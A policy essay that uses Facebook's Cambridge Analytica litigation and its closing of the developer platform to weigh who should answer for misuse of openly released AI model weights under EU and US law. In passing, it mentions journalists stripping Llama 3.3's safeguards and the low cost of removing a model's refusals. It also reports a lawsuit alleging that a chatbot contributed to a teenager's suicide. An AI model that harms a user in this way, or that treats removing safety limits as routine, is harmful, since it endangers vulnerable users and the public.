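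An order like this would work less well on a publisher of weights. It could require tests before a release, but the publisher could not cut off recipients' access afterwards.

### New Mexico and the shareholders

The largest penalty came in October 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion under the state's consumer protection law. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) reports that a jury had found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, based on the number of users or residents in each statement's audience, and the law allows up to $5,000 per violation. The judge found that more than $219 billion was warranted, then reduced the amount to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

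This way of counting measures how many people Facebook misled, not how many people's data Kogan took. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the jurors found an impact on the state's entire population of more than two million. Some of the statements were about hate speech and misinformation, so nobody can tell how much of the $25 billion is for the Cambridge Analytica affair.

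Meta says it will appeal. It had argued that the state did not prove any consumer was misled, and had asked the judge to cap the penalty at $3.45 billion. The money would go to New Mexico's schools, not to the people whose data Kogan sold. According to The Straits Times, six other states had settled their Cambridge Analytica suits in August for $459.2 million.

Shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other directors on Meta's behalf, alleging that the directors had failed to stop repeated privacy violations and had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The shareholders sought at least $7 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The trial began in Delaware on 16 July 2025 and ended almost at once, when the two sides settled for $190 million. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) says this was the first case to reach trial that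 accused directors of failing in their duty of oversight. The court approved the settlement in April 2026, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026).

KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the directors' liability insurance paid the settlement. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the money plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta at least $128 million. The settlement therefore cost the directors little, and Ben got nothing. The suit established that directors may have to defend their oversight at trial, and the same duty would apply to directors who approve a release of weights. But such a suit compensates the company, not outsiders harmed by a release.

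### Whether Ben consented

Canada's courts have looked most closely at the friends of people who used apps. In 2020, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked the Federal Court to rule that Facebook had broken the country's privacy law for businesses. That law requires "meaningful" consent, meaning that a reasonable person would understand what they were agreeing to. The court dismissed the case in 2023, mainly for lack of evidence, since no Facebook users or experts had testified.

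The Federal Court of Appeal reversed this in September 2024. In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc*, Rennie (2024) wrote for a unanimous court that a judge can decide, without hearing from particular users, what a reasonable person would understand. Someone like Anna could at least look up the quiz's privacy policy, but Ben could not because he did not know the quiz existed. On joining Facebook, people like him had effectively agreed to "an unknown disclosure, to an unknown app, at an unknown time".

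Facebook pointed to its Data Policy, which mentioned that friends' apps could receive a person's information. But the policy was about 9,100 words long, and its examples were harmless, such as a music app that shows what your friends like. It also said that an app could use a person's information only in connection with the friend who had given permission. Even someone who read the whole policy and agreed to it would not have agreed to the sale of their information to a political consultancy. The court found that the people who installed the app had not given meaningful consent either, which undercuts Facebook's 2018 claim that everyone involved had consented.

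The court also found that Facebook had failed to safeguard the data. Facebook argued that it could not read every app's privacy policy and was entitled to trust developers to keep their contracts. Rennie accepted that reading them all may have been impossible but called this a problem of Facebook's own making, since it had invited millions of apps onto its platform. He also thought it made little sense to expect a bad actor to honour a contract. Facebook's evidence showed that 46% of developers had not read the relevant policies since launching their apps.

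Facebook had a better argument based on the commissioner's earlier decisions. In 2009 the commissioner recommended a ban on giving apps the data of friends who had not installed them, but then dropped the recommendation, and in a 2010 letter told Facebook that it had met its commitments. The court answered that the letter had also urged Facebook to keep improving its oversight, and that technology had since changed. This seems right in law but a little harsh on Facebook, which had changed its permission screens partly to satisfy the commissioner.

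One finding was that Facebook's conduct after the data had left its platform, including its failure to notify users or ban Kogan in 2015, was "not legally relevant" to the safeguarding duty, except as a sign of how careless it had been before. If a court applied the same reasoning to a model, it would judge the developer on the precautions it took before releasing the weights, not on its inability to recall them.

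The ruling is not final. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* shows that the court agreed in June 2025 to hear Facebook's appeal, heard it on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision. Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* identifies the two issues as what counts as meaningful consent and how far an organization must monitor the third parties to which it discloses personal information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026) still discussed the case as pending in late October.

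According to CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that took part in the appeal, only 272 Canadians installed the app, but Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000. That is about 2,200 people per installer, far more than an ordinary friend list contains, so most of them were presumably friends of people who had installed the app in other countries.

### Britain, Australia and the users who were paid

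The British and Australian cases ended without a court deciding who was right. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed. Facebook appealed, then dropped the appeal in October 2019 and paid without admitting liability.

Australia's privacy regulator sued Facebook in 2020, saying that 53 people in Australia had installed the app and that about 311,000 Australians' data had been at risk. In December 2024 the regulator dropped the suit in return for a A$50 million payment programme, again with no admission of liability. People who had installed the app, or were friends with someone who had, could claim for a specific loss or claim a smaller sum for concern or embarrassment.

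In 2023, a US judge approved a $725 million settlement of a class action over Facebook's sharing of user data. Anyone in the US who had used Facebook between May 2007 and December 2022 could claim a share, whether or not Kogan's app had collected their data. The payments were small. The companies administering them could check claims against Facebook's records of who had accounts and who had been friends with whom.

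### What a licence can disclaim

Someone who downloads Muse Glimmer accepts the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and disclaims liability for damage from its use. Meta's Llama licences also require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over what they did with the model.

These terms can protect Meta from claims by a business that builds a product on Llama and is disappointed with it, but they can't take away the rights of people who never accepted them. If a fraudster uses Llama to cheat Ben's grandmother, she can still bring whatever claim against Meta the law allows. The fraudster's promise to cover Meta's costs is worthless unless Meta can find him and he has the money to pay.

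The law may not give her a claim. Under negligence law in the US and similar systems, she would have to show that Meta owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused her loss. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as the real cause, unless it was foreseeable enough that the defendant should have guarded against it. They are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. A patient injured because someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers would have a better case.

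No court seems to have held a developer liable yet for what a stranger did with downloaded weights. The case that came closest to testing a model supplier's responsibility involved a hosted chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her suit against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide, and against Google, which she said had supplied the underlying model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. She had alleged that Google took a substantial part in building the product, and a company that only publishes a file, without knowing who downloads it, is harder to blame.

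### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates developers directly, so a regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. A company that offers a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model's weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, the company is exempt from the documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

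The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if the model is open. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight the model uses. Judging by the name of Unsloth's copy, Muse Spark Open uses about 42 billion of its weights at a time, so it would exceed the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens (6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10²⁵).

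The European Commission explained the exemption in guidelines published in July 2025. A licence that requires large companies to get separate permission doesn't count as open, so Llama's limit of 700 million users would disqualify it. The Commission's general guide is that someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A person who spends $200 on removing a model's refusals uses far less than that, so the Act puts almost no duties on the person who makes the model dangerous. Ordinary criminal law may still apply to what that person does with it.

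The AI Act allows fines but does not give victims compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation for harm caused by products sold from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so the hospital patient might have a claim and Ben's grandmother would not. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion clearly protects a hobbyist, but it is less clear whether it protects a company that gives away weights to help its business. In 2025 the Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

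### The American rules

California's legislature passed a stricter rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and let the state sue them if they failed. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut down a model, but only the copies under their control.

The law he signed a year later, SB 53, does not make developers pay for what others do with their models. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, and open models are not exempt.

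SB 53 therefore works a little like the FTC's 2012 order. Facebook was liable because it had broken its promises about privacy. That kind of liability creates a bad incentive, because a developer could avoid it for its weights by promising nothing. California removes the incentive for the largest companies by requiring them to publish a plan and holding them to it. But only the state can collect the penalty, and most of the duties don't apply to universities or small companies. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

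When California acted, Congress had passed no general law on AI, only narrower ones such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It makes the person who publishes the picture and the site that shows it responsible, but not the developer of the image model. This is sensible for this harm, because the victim can see the picture and often knows who made it.

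### Victims who cannot name the model

A fraud victim usually can't see anything like that. Ben's grandmother may have only a persuasive email. She probably doesn't know whether an AI wrote it, and an expert might not be able to tell her which model did.

This could defeat her claim even under a law that made developers liable. In a civil case she would normally have to show that a particular model was more likely than not responsible. If five open models could have written the email equally well, the chance that the fraudster used any one of them is 20%. Modified copies make proof harder, since the fraudster may have used a merger of two companies' models.

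Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In 1980 a woman told California's Supreme Court that her cancer was caused by DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy decades earlier. She could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let her sue several manufacturers and have each pay in proportion to its share of the market. That was fair partly because the pills were all made to the same formula. A court would probably not extend the rule to AI models, because some are easier to misuse than others and nobody knows how much fraudsters use each one.

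Ben's position was much better. Facebook's records showed which of his friends had installed the app, and in April 2018 the company began notifying the people affected. He had an account, Facebook had misdescribed its settings, and in many countries he would have had legal rights over his data. He didn't need to prove that Cambridge Analytica had changed his vote, because sharing the data without valid consent could itself be unlawful.

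Some people do have rights like Ben's in a model, because it can memorise details about them from its training data. European data protection regulators said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. But these people may not be the ones someone later harms with the model.

### Whether the misuser alone should pay

Many people think the person who misuses a general tool should answer for it, not the toolmaker. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this case against SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful. If developers of open weights faced the same liability, they might keep their models on their own servers, and the hospitals and laboratories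 that use downloaded models properly would lose them.

American courts have been sympathetic to this view. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by failing to keep the Islamic State off its service. The Court compared social media to mobile phones and email, which criminals also use. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers, partly because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers deliberately helped dealers who sold guns illegally. But both rulings were about aiding someone else's wrongdoing, so they don't settle whether a developer can be liable for its own carelessness.

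Writing for the Canadian court, Rennie instead compared Facebook to a bar, which can be liable for what happens to customers it lets get drunk. He wrote that a host who invites people in for profit can't complain that too many came and some behaved badly. He admitted that the analogy was loose. It is even looser for weights, because a developer that releases them can't watch recipients the way a bartender can watch customers.

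Ng's argument is strong against making developers pay for every misuse but weaker against making them pay for carelessness, because a motor manufacturer that ignores a known danger can also be liable. In a 1947 case the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose testing a model's worst possible behaviour before release costs $1 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing $10 billion of damage. The expected saving is $10 million, so a developer who skips the test is careless by this standard. A developer who runs the test, finds little added danger and publishes the model would not be liable, even if somebody later misused it.

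Facebook could have met such a standard by ending friend permissions earlier, with little harm to most apps. But this kind of liability deters only developers who could pay. Meta can survive a $25 billion judgment. A start-up or university laboratory whose model helped cause the same damage would go bankrupt, and most of the victims would get nothing.

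## What was lost when Facebook closed its platform

Facebook's retreat gives some idea of how people who use downloaded models properly would lose out if developers stopped publishing weights. The restrictions Facebook announced in 2014 ended friend permissions for nearly all apps by 2015. On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks after it confirmed Kogan's sale, it cut much of the access that was left. The 2014 restrictions would have stopped Kogan if they had come sooner. His case does less to justify the 2018 cuts, because most apps had lost access to data about friends long before then.

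### Developers who depended on Facebook

Some apps could not work without friends' data. PBS's *UK accuses Facebook of giving certain companies preferential access to users data* (2018) describes Six4Three's product as an app for searching bikini photos. Six4Three sued Facebook in 2015 after losing access to friends' data, and the UK Parliament later published the company's court documents. The effect on a program like Hogan's, which mapped a person's network, was more regrettable. After the change, it could have shown only those friends who had also installed it.

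Facebook expected closing its platform to hurt startups. Dorsey (2025), in *FTC Trial Reveals Meta Disregard for National Security, Innovation*, quotes an internal slide from early 2014 which said the change would be "killing prospects of many startups". Her article is a hostile opinion piece and gives the phrase without its context, so it is unclear how many startups Facebook had in mind. Nobody seems to have counted the startups that closed.

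Still, the developers' loss is a weak argument against the change, because Ben had never agreed to share his data with them and Facebook should not have given them access to it. They had a stronger complaint about how unevenly Facebook closed the platform.

### Favoured partners and blocked rivals

Facebook kept lists of apps that could use data or features closed to others, a practice known as whitelisting. The final report of the UK Parliament committee, published in February 2019, quotes a November 2013 email discussion that put the number of whitelisted apps at 5,200. The discussion took place five months before Facebook announced the restrictions, so the figure can't be the number of companies it exempted from them. The Department of Justice's figure of more than two dozen is a better guide to how many companies kept the old access.

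Facebook did give some companies special treatment. In February 2015 Netflix wrote that it would be whitelisted for "getting all friends, not just connected friends", and the next month Facebook told Lyft that Lyft had access to mutual friends.

Facebook considered money in these decisions. In August 2013 its employees discussed special access for an app made by the Royal Bank of Canada. One asked whether the bank had an advertising budget tied to the app, and a colleague answered that the campaign would probably be one of Facebook's biggest mobile ad campaigns ever in Canada. In October 2012 Zuckerberg had suggested charging developers about $0.10 per user each year to read data, including data about users' friends, and letting them cover the fee by buying ads. He dropped the idea within weeks and instead wanted apps to let their users share content back to Facebook, because an app that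 didn't might be "good for the world but it's not good for us".

Facebook treated rivals differently. On 24 January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos that let people look for their Facebook friends. A Facebook executive proposed shutting off that access the same day unless anyone objected, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." When employees later sorted more than 40,000 apps into categories, including one for competitors, Sam Lessin wanted to remove access from every lifestyle app "because we are ultimately competitive with all of them".

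The committee thought that losing access "inevitably" made such businesses fail. This is too strong, at least for Vine, which had Twitter's backing and lasted until Twitter announced in October 2016 that it would close the app.

Zuckerberg responded within hours of the documents' publication in December 2018. He wrote that Facebook had changed the platform to shut out "sketchy apps" like Kogan's quiz, and that some of their developers had then sued to regain access to people's data. Facebook also said it stood by its decision to stop people sharing their friends' data with developers, according to DIGIT.

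His explanation fits the end of friend permissions well, but not the blocking of Vine. Other apps could still help people find their Facebook friends, so blocking Vine did little for anyone's privacy. Even for friend permissions, privacy was probably not the only motive. In an October 2012 email about how to make developers pay, Zuckerberg wrote that he was "getting more on board with locking down some parts of platform, including friends data". That was ten months before the internal document in which Facebook objected to users acting as a "proxy" for their friends. Six4Three obtained these emails while it was suing Facebook, so others may exist that show an earlier concern for privacy. But when a company has a good reason to close access and also profits from closing it, outsiders have trouble telling which reason led to the decision.

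### What the courts decided

The FTC sued Facebook for monopolisation in December 2020. It mainly challenged the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but also the way Facebook had cut off rival apps. Besides Vine, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021) lists several messaging apps, a social network called Path that limited how many friends a person could have, and a local social network called Circle. The FTC said that Circle had been gaining 600,000 to 800,000 users a day, and gained almost none after Facebook cut it off in December 2013.

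Dorsey writes that Facebook said Circle had been spamming users, but that internal emails show Facebook wanted to stop a competitor. The fall in new users can't show which motive was the real one, because an app that grows by inviting people's friends will stop growing when it can no longer invite them, whatever the reason.

Judge James Boasberg ruled in June 2021 that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals, so Facebook's policy of refusing them access was lawful in itself. Blocking Vine was also lawful, because Facebook had never dealt with Vine. Cutting off a rival that already has access can be illegal only if the monopolist keeps dealing with others and gives up short-term profit for no plausible reason except to drive the rival out.

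Boasberg thought some of Facebook's decisions might meet this test. But they all dated from 2013, and the FTC had sued under a law that lets a court stop only current or imminent violations. In December 2018, the month Parliament published the documents, Facebook had also dropped its rule against apps that copied its main features.

Boasberg let the FTC revise its complaint. The FTC then alleged that Facebook had invited developers in and "pulled the rug out" from under those it saw as threats. In November 2025, after a trial about Instagram and WhatsApp, Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had failed to prove an illegal monopoly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025). Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the FTC again had to show a violation that was happening or about to happen.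 In October 2026, the FTC asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Facebook has won so far, but the court did not decide whether the company had treated Path and Circle lawfully. In practice, antitrust law offers developers little protection against losing access to somebody else's API, since a developer like Circle could not have waited twelve years for a judgment.

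### What researchers lost

Academics lost the most from the changes of April 2018. Axel Bruns, a social media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes in *After the ‘APIcalypse’* how Facebook cut back the interfaces for public pages, groups and events without warning. On the same day, it closed Instagram's public API, nearly four months ahead of schedule. "APIcalypse" refers to the wave of closures that followed at Facebook and Twitter.

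One loss was Netvizz, a widely used tool for collecting Facebook data that Bernhard Rieder had built at the University of Amsterdam. Facebook put it through a new review and rejected it without explanation. The tool still partly worked, but Rieder stepped back from it, calling the environment "structurally opaque and unhelpful".

Much of the research that used the API was about public pages, partly because academics had ethical doubts about collecting private data. Bruns argues that a dishonest operator could still have bought or scraped data, so the cuts mainly stopped people who followed the rules. He suspects that Facebook also wanted to escape scrutiny, and in a 2026 talk he called the scandal "a convenient excuse" (Bruns (2026), in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*).

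His best evidence concerns a browser plugin rather than the API. In early 2019 the news organisation ProPublica was using the plugin to collect the ads that volunteers saw on Facebook. Facebook changed its page code so that the plugin could no longer recognise ads, and said it was keeping people's information safe. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the volunteers had installed the plugin themselves.

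Bruns has a stake in the issue because the closures damaged his own field, and he says openly that he writes as an activist. He also suggests that Kogan probably broke no agreement if he was acting as a developer, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on selling data. Facebook also had a legitimate reason to be wary, because it had just suffered a scandal that began with an academic's app. Even so, a company worried about a similar scandal could vet researchers and still let them study questions it might find uncomfortable.

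Facebook's replacement served research on social media's effects better than research on the company itself. Facebook supported Social Science One, which two professors at Harvard and Stanford set up to choose projects that would receive Facebook data. After academic and ethical review, the two professors could still reject proposals based on confidential knowledge. Applicants could study social media's effect on elections, but they "should not be investigating internal corporate policies, decisions, or product development". Under that rule, nobody could have used the scheme to find out how Facebook had handled Kogan.

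Nobody seems to have counted the studies that Facebook's closures ended. In 2018 the Danish researcher Anja Bechmann asked colleagues for published work that had used data from platforms' APIs and had a long list within hours, according to Internet Policy Review's *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*. The closest measurement is a survey about Twitter's later decision to close its own API. Bruns reports that 168 research groups answered it, and that about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. Groups that had lost a project were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. More than half of the researchers had also cancelled work because they feared Twitter would sue them.

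### Studying a model without permission

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need the developer's approval to study the model. When the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Llama 3.3, it did not have to ask Meta, which might well have refused. Other people can repeat the test on the same files. But a company that only hosts its model can close a critic's account, as Facebook could refuse Netvizz access.

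However, open weights give AI researchers only part of the kind of access that social media researchers lost. Bruns and his colleagues wanted to know what people were doing on Facebook. The equivalent question about AI is what people ask models to do, and the weights contain no record of that. Only a company that hosts a model could share such records with researchers. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal the training data, so a researcher can find a bias in a model without being able to trace its source.

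Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, sees some practical benefits in open models. She is president of Signal, the private messaging service, which uses a small open model to find and blur faces in photographs. The model runs on the user's phone, so the picture doesn't have to go to a server. She also mentions factories that must keep their data confidential and can run an open model on their own premises.

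But she thinks people expect far too much of open AI. Even with a free copy of the weights, training and running large models takes enormous amounts of data, labour and computing power, and a few companies own most of the infrastructure. She is right about who can build the next model, but the benefit that matters for the comparison with Facebook is more modest. A user with a copy can keep using the model even if the company no longer wants them to.

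### Kaiser's warning about closed providers

Brittany Kaiser, who worked for Cambridge Analytica and gave evidence about it to the UK Parliament in 2018, now argues for open-source AI. In an interview with Davies, *‘We are less protected’ due to AI, says Cambridge Analytica whistleblower*, she says the greater danger is the data that closed providers gather. Governments are buying AI from companies such as OpenAI, and the data officials enter goes to those companies' servers. She compares this to the position of Facebook and Cambridge Analytica a decade ago, but with "a lot more data, especially sensitive data". She wants government agencies to use open-source AI, which the public could audit.

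People who oppose releasing weights usually focus on the copy of the data that Kogan took, while Kaiser worries about the collection Facebook held before he took it. If Ben's tax office pasted his file into a hosted chatbot, the AI company would hold data about him he had never chosen to give it, much as Kogan did. Both fears are reasonable, since Kogan could not have sold data that Facebook had never gathered.

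Her remedy works only if the agency also runs the model on its own machines, because an agency that rents an open model from a cloud company still sends Ben's file to someone else. Even then, a badly run government server can leak. Her claim that there are "no protections" goes too far, since a contract can limit what a closed provider does with the data. But Facebook's experience with the Platform Policy is a reason not to rely on a contract alone.

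Kaiser also has a financial interest, because she leads a subsidiary of the open-source AI company ElizaOS, and the subsidiary aims to help the US public sector build such systems. This interest doesn't make her wrong about data, but her argument doesn't address the danger of misuse. An open model could keep Ben's tax file private and also help a fraudster write to Ben's grandmother.

### A copy its developer cannot switch off

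Facebook's contract with its whitelisted partners allowed the company to end their special access "for convenience at any time". In 2011 Mike Vernal, a Facebook employee who later became a vice-president there, wrote that disabling a legitimate app made developers think "their entire business could disappear at any second".

By contrast, when Meta changed course in April 2026 and launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights, the copies of Llama that businesses were running on their own computers still worked. A developer that has released a model's weights can't stop a fraudster from using them, and for the same reason it can't cut off a customer who has become a competitor.

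Releasing weights also weakens the developer's bargaining position. Because partners needed continued access to its platform, Facebook could discuss whether they were buying enough advertising. Meta has no such hold over a company that already has the weights, though the Llama licence still gives it some legal power over a respectable business. Muse Glimmer's users are safer because the Apache 2.0 licence grants irrevocable copyright permissions to those who follow its terms.

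The protection covers only what a user already has. If the developer stops publishing, users get no further corrections or new models from it. Outsiders can fix some of a model's faults by fine-tuning, but a model trained in 2024 contains no information about a law passed in 2026 unless someone supplies the text.

Going without newer models is a serious loss for some users. A security company that kept using Kimi K3 would face attackers who had downloaded K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking. But a hospital that uses a model to sort letters may be content with the same one for years.

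Most users can also switch. A business that wanted something newer than Llama in April could download a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot, though it would have to test its product again. Path, by contrast, could get people's Facebook friend lists only from Facebook. If other developers all stopped publishing models, users would have nothing newer to download, but they would fall behind gradually and have time to make other plans, which Vine did not have when Facebook cut off its access.

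In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, its large successor to Llama, under a stricter licence. Companies had to accept the new terms to use it, but those satisfied with their old copy of Llama could ignore them.
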